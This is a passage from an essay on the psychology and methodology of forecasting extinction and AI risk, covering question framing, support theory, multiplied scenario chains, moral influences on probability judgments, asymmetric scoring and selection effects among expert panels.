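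Wording affected answers about timing more. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, even though an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. The occupation question came after several questions about particular jobs, and only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Neither difference obviously explains the 69-year gap. The answer format also mattered. Researchers who named the year by which the task milestone would have a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while the equivalent figure from those who gave probabilities for fixed years was 34 years. Grace and colleagues treat such effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts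 they collected.

### Listing the ways it could happen

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation for some of these patterns in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description *A* has some support *s*(*A*), meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind, and the judged probability of *A* as against *B* is

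*s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

A detailed description reminds people of possibilities that a general one leaves out, so the probabilities they give the parts usually add up to more than the probability they give the whole. In one experiment, Stanford students estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death had a given cause. The average estimate for "natural causes" was 58%, but the averages for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. The total for unnatural causes also rose, from 32% to 53%, when they were broken down in the same way.

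This may be why AI researchers gave higher answers when the question mentioned a loss of control, which suggests a way extinction could happen. Karger and colleagues warn that splitting a question by date or place can have the same effect, so that a forecaster's figures for a war in each of three years together imply more risk than their figure for the whole period. But the effect did not dominate in the XPT, where superforecasters' estimates for separate causes of extinction added up to less than half of their estimate for the total.

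### Dividing probability among the options

The number of options in a question affects the answer, as does their content. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen argued that people start by dividing their probability evenly among the categories they are shown, then adjust too little for what they know. Their five studies found that people gave different probabilities when the experimenters changed the categories, both for separate events and for ranges of a quantity. Knowledge of the subject reduced the bias, but leading decision analysts still showed it.

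A simple formula illustrates the effect. Suppose a person believes the probability is *b* but gives a weight *w* to an even split among *n* options. Their answer will be

*w*/*n* + (1 − *w*)*b*

If a person's own estimate (*b*) is 1% and they give a weight (*w*) of 0.2 to an even split among the options, they will answer 10.8% to a yes-or-no question and 4.8% when extinction is one of five options. The AI researchers' mean answers fit this pattern, at 9.0% with five options and 16.2% for the direct question. However, the questions differed in other ways, and in 2022 the means were much closer, at 14% with five options and 15.7% for the direct question.

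The 2026 Delphi study could have the same bias because its experts divided their probability among five levels of harm. Someone with no information who split it evenly would give catastrophe a 20% chance, and the panel's estimate for dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5%. The panel's other estimates were mostly lower, so the experts were not just splitting evenly. But a bias toward 20% would have raised any estimate that would otherwise have been below 20%.

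An answer of 50% to a yes-or-no question can come from splitting the probability evenly between the two outcomes, but people also say "fifty-fifty" to mean they have no idea. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, investigated a suspicious excess of 50% answers in surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. In their two studies, the excess appeared when people could write in any number and disappeared when they chose from a scale with the options marked on it. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, looked at how analysts might redistribute the excess 50% answers after a survey.

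A few answers of 50% from people who have no idea can greatly raise the mean estimate of extinction risk, and they can also raise the median. If 20 people answer this way and 80 others have varied, informed opinions, the median of all 100 answers can be as high as about the 62nd percentile of the informed 80.

### Multiplying the steps

Splitting a scenario into steps that must all happen has the opposite effect from listing alternative causes. Estimating each step and multiplying is useful because it avoids a mistake people make when they judge the combination directly. In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions* (1985), Fischhoff asked people for the probability that three independent events would all occur. Fewer than half consistently kept their answer at or below the probability of the least likely event, and respondents as a group greatly overestimated the combined probability.

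Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 in this way. His first four steps, up to power-seeking that does great damage, multiply to 13.5%. Carlsmith then gave a 40% chance that the power-seeking would grow until it permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity, and a 95% chance that this would be an existential catastrophe:

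0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Small changes to all six probabilities can greatly change their product. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, while six at 60% give 4.7%, less than a fifth as much. Few people could say whether their confidence in a claim such as "there will be strong incentives to build these systems" is closer to 60% or 80%. By May 2022 Carlsmith's estimate had risen above 10%. Raising each of his first five steps by 6 to 12 percentage points would be enough to double his original figure.

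Multiplication also goes wrong if people forget that each probability must assume the earlier steps have happened. Suppose AI is equally likely to be a dangerous kind of technology, with a 90% chance of each of six steps happening, or a manageable kind, with a 30% chance of each. Taken alone, every step has a 60% chance, and multiplying gives 4.7%. The true chance of all six is about 27%, because if the first few steps happen, the technology is probably the dangerous kind, which makes the remaining steps likely too. Carlsmith stated his steps conditionally, but it is hard to judge the sixth step as if five alarming things had already happened.

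Long chains can also understate the risk because cautious people avoid answers near 100%. Someone who gives 90% to each of six practically certain steps will cut the total by almost half. A chain also covers only one route to disaster, and Carlsmith notes that there are other reasons to worry about AI. Estimates therefore tend to rise when more causes are listed and fall when more steps are listed. Two honest analysts can reach very different totals by laying out the problem differently, and an advocate can pick the layout that gives the answer they want.

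### Which remedies work

Odds scales and logarithmic scales give people room to express small probabilities. On a logarithmic scale, 1 in 100 is as far from 1 in 1,000 as it is from 1 in 10. Researchers have tested the odds format more than most remedies, with mixed results. In the 2015 studies, giving people other risks for comparison reduced the most extreme overestimates but did not make their answers more consistent across scales.

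Researchers can check accuracy by asking about rare events with known rates. For example, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than 1 in a million, then 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The right answer is about 1 in 50,000. Karger said that a larger experiment led by Pavel Atanasov was finding some formats more accurate than others, but it had collected forecasts from only a few hundred people. Even if one format were clearly the most accurate, the experiment would have shown this only for events with base rates.

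Another option for quantities such as the number of deaths is to ask forecasters for cutoffs instead of probabilities, such as the death toll they think has only a 1% chance of being exceeded. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, note that tournaments have commonly split the range of possible values into bins and asked for the probability of each. With cutoffs, there are no bins for people to spread their probability across.

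It is less clear whether practice helps. Real events provide little of it, since someone who answers 1,000 questions about independent 1-in-1,000 events has a 37% chance of seeing none of them happen. Karger and colleagues proposed training forecasters in simulated worlds, where they could make many judgments below 1% and learn how accurate they were. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) leaves open how much the training used for superforecasters can improve judgments of rare, high-impact events. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, described plans to measure whether top forecasters can tell very small probabilities apart. If they can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, she notes, some advocates of precaution would treat the lower figure as the higher one.

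Coherence checks look for answers that can't all be true, such as a higher probability for one cause of a catastrophe than for all causes combined. They are easy to run and don't require a known outcome, so they can be used for questions about extinction. Stan Pinsent, commenting on Morris, suggested showing forecasters what their answers imply. Someone who gave 1% to existential catastrophe from all biological causes and 0.8% to natural pandemics would learn that they had attributed 80% of the risk to natural pandemics, and could then revise their answers. A check can show that two answers conflict but not which one is wrong, and someone who wants a high total can restore consistency by raising the lower answer.

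Conditional trees deal with one of the main faults of a chain, because they keep the branches on which a step fails. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with a tree that first asks whether AI will be strong at software engineering by 2030, and gives that a 50% chance. It then asks whether annual world economic growth will exceed 15% by 2045, which has a 45% chance if AI is strong and a 10% chance if not. The chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2070 depends on both answers:

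| AI strong at software engineering? | Growth above 15%? | Chance of reaching this branch | Chance of catastrophe on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 22.5% | 20% |
| Yes | No | 27.5% | 8% |
| No | Yes | 5% | 5% |
| No | No | 45% | 1% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives 7.4%. Following only the "yes" branches, as a chain does, would give 4.5% and miss more than a third of the risk.

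A tree's usefulness depends on its questions, so Karger and colleagues also proposed scoring each question with an "evidence ratio." For a question *A* and a catastrophe *X*, this ratio is the gap between forecasters' average estimates of *X* with and without *A*, divided by the typical spread of their estimates on each branch. A question about AI's programming ability should score well, but one about whether the Red Sox will win the World Series should score close to zero because the answer has no bearing on extinction.

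Karger and colleagues' 2022 paper describes plans for practice, coherence checks and trees, and the numbers in its tree are made up for illustration. Trees also require forecasters to supply more probabilities. At the end of each branch, forecasters must still estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If a forecaster writes 1% there because it feels like the lowest acceptable answer, that error will carry into the total.

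## Do moral commitments change the probabilities people report?

Moral commitments could lead people who read the same question and know the same facts to give different answers. This may have happened during the pandemic. In July 2020 the Texas Medical Association published a chart ranking everyday activities by the risk of catching COVID-19. It rated going to the beach as riskier than sitting in a doctor's waiting room, although researchers had already found outdoor spaces to be safer than indoor ones. O'Connor, Relihan and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments Impact Perceived Risks From COVID-19 Exposure*, found similar charts in several countries. They suspect that the public health experts who made the charts were partly judging what people ought to do.

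### Beliefs and reports

If that suspicion is right, there are two possible explanations, and the chart would look the same under both. The value of seeing a doctor may have led the experts to believe that waiting rooms were fairly safe, which would be a motivated belief. Or they may have known that waiting rooms were riskier but ranked them low so that sick people would keep their appointments, which would be a strategic report.

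Proper scoring rules discourage strategic reports but don't correct motivated beliefs, so the two problems need different remedies. Some survey answers also differ from the respondent's beliefs for non-strategic reasons, as when someone ticks "very dangerous" just to express disapproval.

Researchers can test whether people report what they believe in a few ways. They can let people express their moral views separately, which should reduce any distortion that came only from wanting to express disapproval. They can pay for correct answers, so that an insincere answer costs money. Or they can compare the judgments people condemn in public with the ones they make themselves. None of these tests is decisive. Payment, for instance, may also make people think harder and correct some sincere mistakes.

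### Disapproval and danger

Many people think leaving a child alone is wrong because it is dangerous. In *No Child Left Alone*, Thomas, Stanford and Sarnecka (2016) ran six studies to test whether moral disapproval also makes people think it is more dangerous. About 1,500 participants read stories about children of various ages whose parents were away for various lengths of time, according to UC Irvine's *Our assessment of parents is more informed by moral judgment than actual risks* (2016). Each story had five versions, which differed only in the reason for the parent's absence. In one, an accident kept the parent away, and in the others the parent left on purpose to work, volunteer for a charity, relax or meet a lover.

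Participants rated the danger to the child from 1 to 10. The average rating was 6.99 and the most common was 10, according to an extract from the paper in Bet On It's *Helicopter Parenting and Moral Causation*. People saw more danger when the parent's reason for being absent was less acceptable. For one story, Macmillan Learning reports an average of 5.47 when the absence was an accident and 8.28 when the parent was meeting a lover.

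Participants who considered only the risk should have judged children safer after a planned absence than after an accident, because a parent who plans to leave can first buckle the child in, park in the shade or hand over a phone. Instead, they thought children were safer after an accident than after any planned absence. That result would remain unexplained even if participants inferred, as they reasonably might, that a parent who leaves a child to meet a lover is careless in other ways too.

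In the fourth study, the team also asked participants whether the mother had done something wrong. Thomas expected this to reduce the bias by giving people another way to express disapproval, but UC Irvine's *Why are we so afraid to leave children alone?* (2016) reports that it increased the bias. This is evidence, though not proof, that the ratings were more than an outlet for disapproval, because the extra question may have drawn people's attention to morality. A danger rating also isn't a probability, and some participants may have chosen 10 to mean "very bad" rather than "very likely."

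In a preregistered study by O'Connor and colleagues, 841 Americans read stories about people exposed to COVID-19 and rated the risk of infection "from just this exposure event." In one story, a man gets stuck in an elevator for 25 minutes with five strangers. Some participants read that he was rushing to help an elderly neighbor whose air conditioning had failed in dangerous heat, and others read that he was on his way to buy cocaine. Across six such stories, participants rated the exposure as riskier when the person had a bad reason for being there than when the reason was good, but only by 0.11 standard deviations. Political views had a larger association with the ratings, which were 0.20 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation increase in conservatism.

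The COVID-19 effect is much smaller than the gap in the story about the parent and the lover. This may be because people had heard a lot about how the virus spreads by January 2021, when the study took place, whereas few know how often a child left alone for half an hour comes to harm. If moral views influence estimates more when people have less evidence, they should especially affect estimates of extinction, but neither study tested this.

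### Moral views about policies

Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto found that moral views also correlate with beliefs about whether policies work. They surveyed 1,567 visitors to a psychology website about the death penalty, the forceful interrogation of terrorism suspects, stem cell research and teaching teenagers about condoms. Pacific Standard's *Red ‘Facts,’ Blue ‘Facts’* reports that participants rated on a seven-point scale how wrong each practice would be even if it achieved its aims, then estimated its drawbacks and benefits. People who thought condom education was wrong even if it prevented pregnancy and disease were more likely to doubt that condoms prevent them.

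These participants may have opposed condom education because they thought condoms didn't work, rather than the other way around. To test whether moral views can change factual beliefs, Liu and Ditto ran an experiment, described in Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*. Participants gave their views on the death penalty before and after reading an essay that argued it is either inherently right or inherently wrong. No essay mentioned deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other consequence. Participants who read an essay against the death penalty nevertheless became more inclined to think that it leads to the execution of innocent people and fails to prevent crime, while those who read an essay in favor moved in the opposite direction.

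Liu and colleagues explain this as a desire for coherence. People find it uncomfortable to think that the right policy will turn out badly, and their gut feelings about right and wrong are hard to change, so they adjust their beliefs about consequences. Someone who becomes convinced that AI companies have no right to gamble with humanity's survival might come to think the gamble more likely to fail, without having learned anything new about AI. Likewise, someone who thinks it wrong to withhold a technology that could cure diseases might come to think the technology safer. Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, in *What is right is right*, call this construction of factual support for a moral view "factualization."

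Expertise may not stop people's morals from influencing their estimates. Liu and Ditto found that people with strong moral convictions who thought themselves well informed were more likely to bring their factual beliefs into line with their morals. Those traits are surely common among people who study existential risk for a living. Warnings to be objective may not help much either, because a person who feels a duty to believe something will not see the belief as a bias to correct. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* reports three studies in which people treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for believing things that the evidence did not support, such as a friend's innocence.

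### Base rates people refuse to use

Moral commitments can also make people reject evidence. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied "forbidden base rates," which are statistics that people think it immoral to use, however accurate. For example, an insurer might charge more in neighborhoods where houses often burn down, which looks like ordinary good practice until one learns that most of the residents are Black. Committed racial egalitarians were the least likely to use base rates connected with race, and the angriest at people who did.

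People who refuse to use a base rate openly may still use it privately. In *People make the same Bayesian judgment they criticize in others*, participants condemned the morals and intelligence of someone who judged two people differently because they belonged to different groups. They gave that person less money and paid to punish them. But when participants made the judgment themselves, they also used group membership, much as a statistician would.

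A forecaster could be in a similar position. Humanity's long survival is relevant to the risk of extinction, but anyone who cites it as a reason for calm may seem callous to people who think complacency could kill everyone. The forecaster might then leave it out of a written argument but still weigh it privately, or might stop considering it. Someone who read only the written argument could not tell which had happened.

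### What happens when people are paid for the right answer

American Democrats and Republicans often disagree even about matters of record, such as whether the deficit rose under Bill Clinton. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock, Alan Gerber, Seth Hill and Gregory Huber tried to separate what people believe from what they report by offering some participants small payments for correct answers. In the first of two experiments, the payments cut the gap between the parties by more than half. In the second, they also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know," and the gap shrank by about 80%.

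The results of paying for "don't know" answers suggest that many partisans had no firm belief about the facts and gave answers that flattered their side. People who have no idea how likely extinction is may be tempted to do the same when a questionnaire requires a probability.

In *You Cannot be Serious*, Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna surveyed nationally representative samples about economic conditions. Paying people for accurate answers significantly narrowed the gap between the answers of supporters and opponents of the president's party, and so did an on-screen message asking people to answer accurately. The message's effect is encouraging for questions about extinction, where forecasters can't be paid based on the outcome but can still be asked to be accurate.

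These studies show that a large part of a partisan gap can come from how people report their beliefs rather than from the beliefs themselves, but the proportion may differ for catastrophic risk. A Democrat who misstates the deficit usually knows, or could work out, that the answer is doubtful. A researcher who has worried about AI for ten years is more likely to mean what they say, and payment would do little to change a sincere belief.

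### Does a worse outcome seem more likely?

Extinction might seem more or less likely simply because it would be so bad. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, tested whether the severity of an outcome affects how likely people think it is. Participants saw a picture of an orchard made up of 2,236 colored cells, too many to count, each standing for a tree. Yellow cells stood for trees with bad apples and made up less than 5% of one picture, half of another and more than 90% of a third. Some participants read that the bad apples were fatally poisonous and that the farmer's young daughter often picked fruit there. Others read that the bad apples were merely sour. All participants estimated the chance that the girl would pick a bad apple if she chose at random.

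The pictures were identical, but participants who had read about poison gave higher estimates. The effect appeared in three successive groups of 73, 100 and 227 people. It was small. Depending on the study, severity accounted for 2% to 9% of the variation in estimates that other factors left unexplained.

Two further studies using a different scenario found no such effect. Harris (2009), in *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability*, describes a bomber that is running out of fuel and must drop its bomb. The bomb will either land harmlessly in a river or explode on the land beside it. Participants gave about the same probability that the bomb would hit the land whether the land was a crowded city or empty fields.

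In one story the farmer could still keep his daughter out of the orchard, while in the other nobody could redirect the bomb. To test whether this difference mattered, Harris and colleagues told one group that the farmer was deciding whether to put up an electric fence and wanted an estimate to help him. They told another group that he had run out of options. The first group gave higher estimates for the same poisonous orchard. In a final study, participants estimated where debris from training flights would fall. On average, danger to a populated town raised estimates only when the air force was still choosing a site, although the interaction between severity and control was not statistically significant.

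Harris explains these results by the difference in harm between the two possible errors. If the estimate is too low, the girl could die, and if it is too high, the farmer would build an unnecessary fence, so people err on the high side. Fear is a less plausible explanation, because people tend to feel it most when they have no control, and the effect disappeared when they had none. On this account, an outcome's badness affects how likely it seems only indirectly, when the estimate will guide a decision and one error would be much worse than the other.

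Most estimates of extinction risk are more like the orchard case than the bomber case, because governments and donors want them to help decide what to do. The explanation would also fit the XPT results, where the groups agreed about asteroids but disagreed about human-made dangers, over which people have more control. However, the better data on asteroids would explain the same pattern.

### Wishful thinking

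Hope could push estimates the other way. If people overestimate the probability of pleasant outcomes, they should underestimate the risk of extinction. Psychologists have looked for this wishful thinking since the 1950s and found surprisingly little of it. In the largest direct test that Harris reviews, Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu found that people rated good outcomes as more probable than neutral ones in only 30% of about 1,300 judgments. Harris ran four studies with pleasant outcomes and also found no effect.

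Some of the apparent evidence is more about what people report than what they believe. In a classic experiment, people guess whether they will draw a marked card from a deck, and they say yes more often when a marked card wins them something. Paul Windschitl and colleagues offer evidence that these people choose to guess hopefully while still judging the odds realistically. In another experiment, people thought a particular light was more likely to flash when a flash would win them money than when it would lose them money. Harris points out that they may have reasonably doubted that a psychologist would let them end up losing money.

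Wishful thinking may influence what people look at more than how they judge it. Bar-Hillel and Budescu suggest that many apparent cases of it outside the laboratory amount to "an unbiased evaluation of a biased body of evidence." Gowers fits this description, since he admitted that he put off thinking about extinction for fear of the conclusion. People who fear a high estimate can avoid it by not making an estimate, and those who do make one may have been more worried than most to begin with. A survey that reached only people who had made estimates would show no wishful thinking.

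### How much of this concerns experts

None of these experiments asked experts to judge the probability of human extinction. Their participants were mostly members of the public answering questions about apples, absent parents and politics, usually within a few minutes and with nothing at stake.

The closest evidence about professionals comes from medicine and weather forecasting. Harris cites studies in which people reading medical scans overestimated the chance that a growth was malignant and weather forecasters overestimated the chance of severe weather. These experts appear to have leaned toward the safer mistake, but the studies can't isolate the effect of severity, because malignant tumors and severe storms are also rare, and people tend to overestimate rare events whether or not they are bad.

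Extinction forecasters also differ from the experiments' participants. Many have practice with probabilities and spend months on the subject, which should reduce the effect of their values on their estimates. But they also care more about the outcome and get no feedback on it, which could increase the effect. The experiments make it plausible that values affect estimates of extinction, but give no basis for estimating the size of the effect or adjusting anyone's figure.

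### Treating a missed catastrophe as worse than a false alarm

It is possible, however, to calculate how much a perfectly consistent forecaster would exaggerate if they treated one error as worse than the other. Suppose a missed catastrophe counts *w* times as much as a false alarm. Take the quadratic (Brier) penalty and multiply it by *w* if the catastrophe happens. A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* and reports *q* then expects a penalty of

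*wp*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

Raising *q* slightly lowers the first term at a rate of 2*wp*(1 − *q*) and raises the second at a rate of 2(1 − *p*)*q*. The expected penalty is lowest where these rates are equal, which gives

*q* = *wp*/(*wp* + 1 − *p*)

The formula is easier to understand in odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

*q*/(1 − *q*) = *w* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

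The best report therefore multiplies the odds by *w*. Weighting the logarithmic score the same way gives the same result. When *w* = 1, the rule is proper and the best report is *p*. The table shows the best reports for higher weights.

| Actual belief | Best report if *w* = 10 | Best report if *w* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 50% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% |

A weight of 10 turns a belief of 1% into a report of 9.2%, and that weight is modest for an error that could kill everyone. A weight of about eight would turn the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI into the AI experts' 3%. A gap of that size could therefore arise without any disagreement about the facts, though this doesn't show that the experts applied such a weight.

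A reader who doesn't know the weight a forecaster applied can't infer what the forecaster believes. A published 10% could come from someone who believes 10% and applies no weight, someone who believes 1.1% and applies a weight of 10, or someone who believes 0.11% and applies a weight of 100.

The weight also does harm if a decision-maker applies it a second time. Suppose an unnecessary precaution causes a loss of 1 unit, an unprevented catastrophe causes a loss of 10, and a correct decision causes none. The precaution is then worthwhile if 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, so *p* must be above 1/11, or about 9.1%. A minister given the forecaster's honest estimate of 1% will decline the precaution. If the forecaster has already applied the weight of 10, the minister will hear 9.2% and approve it, although both of them accept values and beliefs on which it isn't worthwhile. Applying the weight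 twice makes a catastrophe count 100 times as much as a false alarm, a ratio neither of them chose.

### Can scientists leave the values to someone else?

This arithmetic seems to support a simple division of labor in which forecasters supply probabilities and politicians supply values. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether that division is possible. The argument that it isn't is called inductive risk, meaning the risk of drawing the wrong conclusion from evidence that is never conclusive.

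*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Richard Rudner, 1953) is the classic argument that scientists make ethical judgments as part of their work. No evidence proves a hypothesis conclusively, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject it. Rudner argued that this depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical judgment. For example, people should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

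Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, instead of accepting or rejecting it, and let other people act on that probability. He added that one finding may inform many decisions with different stakes, so no single standard of acceptance could suit them all. The same applies to extinction forecasts. A charity choosing where to send a grant and a government deciding whether to ban a technology face different consequences if a forecast is wrong, so a forecast adjusted for one would mislead the other.

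Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 1% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 1%, and so must also have decided that the evidence is sufficient. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that a person may be 1% confident in something without accepting a further hypothesis about it.

Heather Douglas moved the dispute to an earlier stage of research in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Before scientists have any probability to report, they must choose methods and classify evidence, and mistakes in either can cause harm. In one of her examples, pathologists examined slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about which showed cancer. Counting the borderline slides as cancer makes regulators more likely to restrict a harmless exposure and less likely to permit a harmful one. Any probability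 later calculated from the slides depends on that choice.

Katie Steele argues in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012) that values can also enter at the end of the process, when advisers report their beliefs. Advisers often have to use a scale that somebody else has chosen, such as the standard verbal categories in climate reports. If their beliefs don't fit the scale exactly, they must decide which way to err, and that decision depends partly on the consequences of each error.

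Both objections are especially strong for extinction. A forecaster who uses Laplace's rule must first choose when to start the count. A forecaster who thinks the probability is "somewhere between 0.1% and 5%" must still report a single number. Values can influence either choice even when the forecaster is honest.

Still, Douglas and Steele's points don't justify multiplying the odds by 10. A forecaster who has to make a debatable choice can disclose it, or give the answers that other choices would have produced, so that readers can judge for themselves. Readers can't do this when the forecaster hides a weight inside the final figure. Forecasters may not be able to meet Jeffrey's ideal fully, but they can meet it to a greater or lesser degree.

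### A firewall between accuracy and advocacy

Karger and colleagues took a similar position in their 2022 proposal for tournaments on existential risk. They would keep the scoring neutral, though they noted that some scholars want to replace proper scoring rules with rules that punish underestimates more, because those scholars consider underestimating such risks the much more serious error. Policy-makers can take the unbiased estimates, decide how much worse a missed catastrophe would be, and set their priorities accordingly. Karger and colleagues call this separation a "methodological firewall" between accuracy and advocacy.

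Karger and colleagues consider a case in which policy-makers ignore any risk below 1%, even when a billion lives are at stake. A forecaster who believes the risk is 0.3% might then be tempted to say 1%. The researchers would rather teach policy-makers to take small probabilities seriously, because exaggeration could damage forecasters' credibility. That argument persuades only people who expect to need their credibility later. Someone who thinks the catastrophe may be a few years away could see a damaged reputation as a minor loss.

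Karger and colleagues hypothesize that the schools of thought that see catastrophe as imminent will overestimate the risks, deny that their overestimates are strategic, and support skewed scoring rules most strongly. Parts of this hypothesis are hard to test. Nobody can show that a forecast of extinction is an overestimate while the outcome is unknown. A denial doesn't distinguish strategic forecasters from sincere ones, because a sincere forecaster accused of exaggerating would deny it too.

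Karger and colleagues also suggest checking whether disagreements about policy come from facts or values. Suppose the world already spends $10 billion a year on monitoring asteroids, and a team must decide whether to keep that spending or move it to a larger threat, such as engineered pandemics. The organizers could then present the same monitoring system as one of several new options. If the team aims to save the most lives, this change should not affect its decision. A team that favors monitoring only when it already exists shows a preference for the status quo, perhaps as a precaution against doing harm by acting. Karger and colleagues concede that such checks can't make the conclusions free of values. The third part of their prediction would be easier to check, because organizers could ask participants which scoring rule they favor and compare the answers with their forecasts.

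## Does belonging to a community change the estimate?

Many of the people who estimate extinction risk have ties to the same community. According to the XPT's full report, about 42% of its experts and about 9% of its superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and treats existential risk as one of its main causes. In the previous year, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk.

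A community like this could give higher estimates than outsiders for four reasons. People who already worry about extinction may choose to work on it, and organizers who need experts may ask people they know. Both can make a panel unrepresentative without changing anybody's mind. Members may also adopt one another's figures, and some have jobs or grants that depend on others taking the danger seriously. These pressures can change what a member believes or says. None of this makes the community wrong, since someone who became a cancer researcher after losing a parent to cancer may still know more about the disease than anyone else consulted.

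### Who joins and who gets asked

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 put the risk of extinction at 20% and 900 put it at 1%. If half of the worried researchers agree to join a panel, but only a tenth of the others do, the panel will have 50 worried members and 90 unworried ones. Worried researchers would then make up 36% of the panel, compared with 10% of the field. The average estimate would be 7.8% on the panel and 2.9% in the field, only because the worried researchers were more likely to join.

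In general, if worried people are *r* times as likely to join, their odds of being on the panel rise by a factor of *r*:

share on panel / (1 − share on panel) = *r* × share in field / (1 − share in field)

The median is more robust than the mean here. It stays at 1% until *r* passes 9, when worried people become the majority and it jumps to 20%. With a more realistic spread of opinions, it would rise gradually. Several mild filters can together produce an *r* of about five. If worried people are 1.7 times as likely as others to enter the field, to be invited and to accept, the combined factor is 4.9.

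The XPT had filters at each of these stages. The organizers contacted groups working on existential risk, university departments and company laboratories, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Karger said in Rodriguez and Harris's interview that they also asked their professional networks to forward the invitation. About 500 people applied to join the four-month project, and Karger described the result as "in many ways a convenience sample." Fifteen of the 80 experts were generalists who studied long-run risks to humanity, which few people are likely to study unless they think the risks are considerable.

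Selection can also work in the other direction. Three superforecasters told Karger they didn't want to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks, so those who did may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. Karger also suggested that the most alarmed experts may have stayed away because they would rather spend 50 hours reducing a risk than forecasting it. He was not very concerned about this, because the XPT's expert estimates resembled those in earlier studies. That is only mildly reassuring, since the earlier studies may have drawn on the same sort of volunteers.

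The meetup figures put a rough limit on how much effective altruism could have affected the experts' median. In the most extreme case, every expert who had attended a meetup gave a higher estimate than every expert who had not. The experts' median would then fall at the 86th percentile of the non-attendees' estimates, and the typical non-attendee's estimate could be far below the published figure. For the superforecasters, the same calculation gives only the 55th percentile. The 42% attendance rate covers experts on all subjects, not just the 30 or so who specialized in AI, and it doesn't show whether attendees gave higher estimates. Even a table of estimates by attendance wouldn't show whether the meetups had made people more worried or had attracted people who were already worried.

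### Borrowed estimates

Karger recalled reading arguments in the XPT in which experts justified a forecast by saying it came from Toby Ord's book. The tournament's background material listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%. The superforecasters had the same list and still gave a median of 0.38% for extinction from AI, so the list could explain their difference from the experts only if the experts gave it more weight. The experts may have done so because they knew and trusted the people who made the estimates. Well-known estimates can also discourage higher forecasts. One participant, who put extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others had treated Ord's 10% as the most alarmist answer a sensible person could give.

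Deferring to someone who has thought harder about a question is often wise, but it can mislead whoever collects the answers. Suppose Maria has studied the subject and says 10%, while Ben and Chloe each privately lean toward 2%. Ben averages his figure with Maria's and says 6%. Chloe averages her own figure with both of theirs and also says 6%. The three stated estimates average 7.3%, but the three private ones average only 4.7%, because Maria's opinion influenced the other two answers. Anyone who then consults all three will hear what sounds like broad agreement on 6% to 10%.

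*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* asks people to name the person they are relying on if they have no view of their own about when advanced AI will arrive, and suggests doing the same for p(doom). The post also invited readers to take a survey on the subject. In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites popular with people who worry about AI, answered it. They most often said they relied on their own judgment or on Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for forecasts of AI progress. The survey may overstate how many people rely on their own judgment, because those with independent views had more reason to respond. One reader commented that even views that felt like their own were heavily influenced by dates that Cotra and others had published.

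A forecaster in *Broad Timelines* usually states probabilities closer to what they would believe without deferring to anyone, to avoid starting a cascade in which people adopt each other's opinions. But they add that it is hard to separate what they would believe independently from what they believe after deferring, because their own views come from talking to many different people. Asking forecasters for estimates both with and without deference would at least show how large they think the difference is.

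### Jobs and funding

If a researcher employed to prevent an AI catastrophe concluded that it had a one-in-a-million chance of happening, they would weaken the case for their own job. Researchers who reach that conclusion may leave the field, which would raise the average estimate among those who remain, and others may find reasons not to reach it. Employees of AI companies have a financial reason to think the danger is small, unless alarm helps sell the products, as some critics suspect.

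Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some of the experts in their 2026 Delphi study may work for organizations with commercial or policy interests in AI. They argue that anonymity and reporting only combined results limit the influence of individual interests. Anonymity does prevent experts from winning an employer's approval with a particular answer, but it has less effect on beliefs that their jobs have already shaped. Averaging cancels the effect of an interest only if other panelists have opposing ones. If most of the panel would benefit from greater concern about AI, that will still affect the average.

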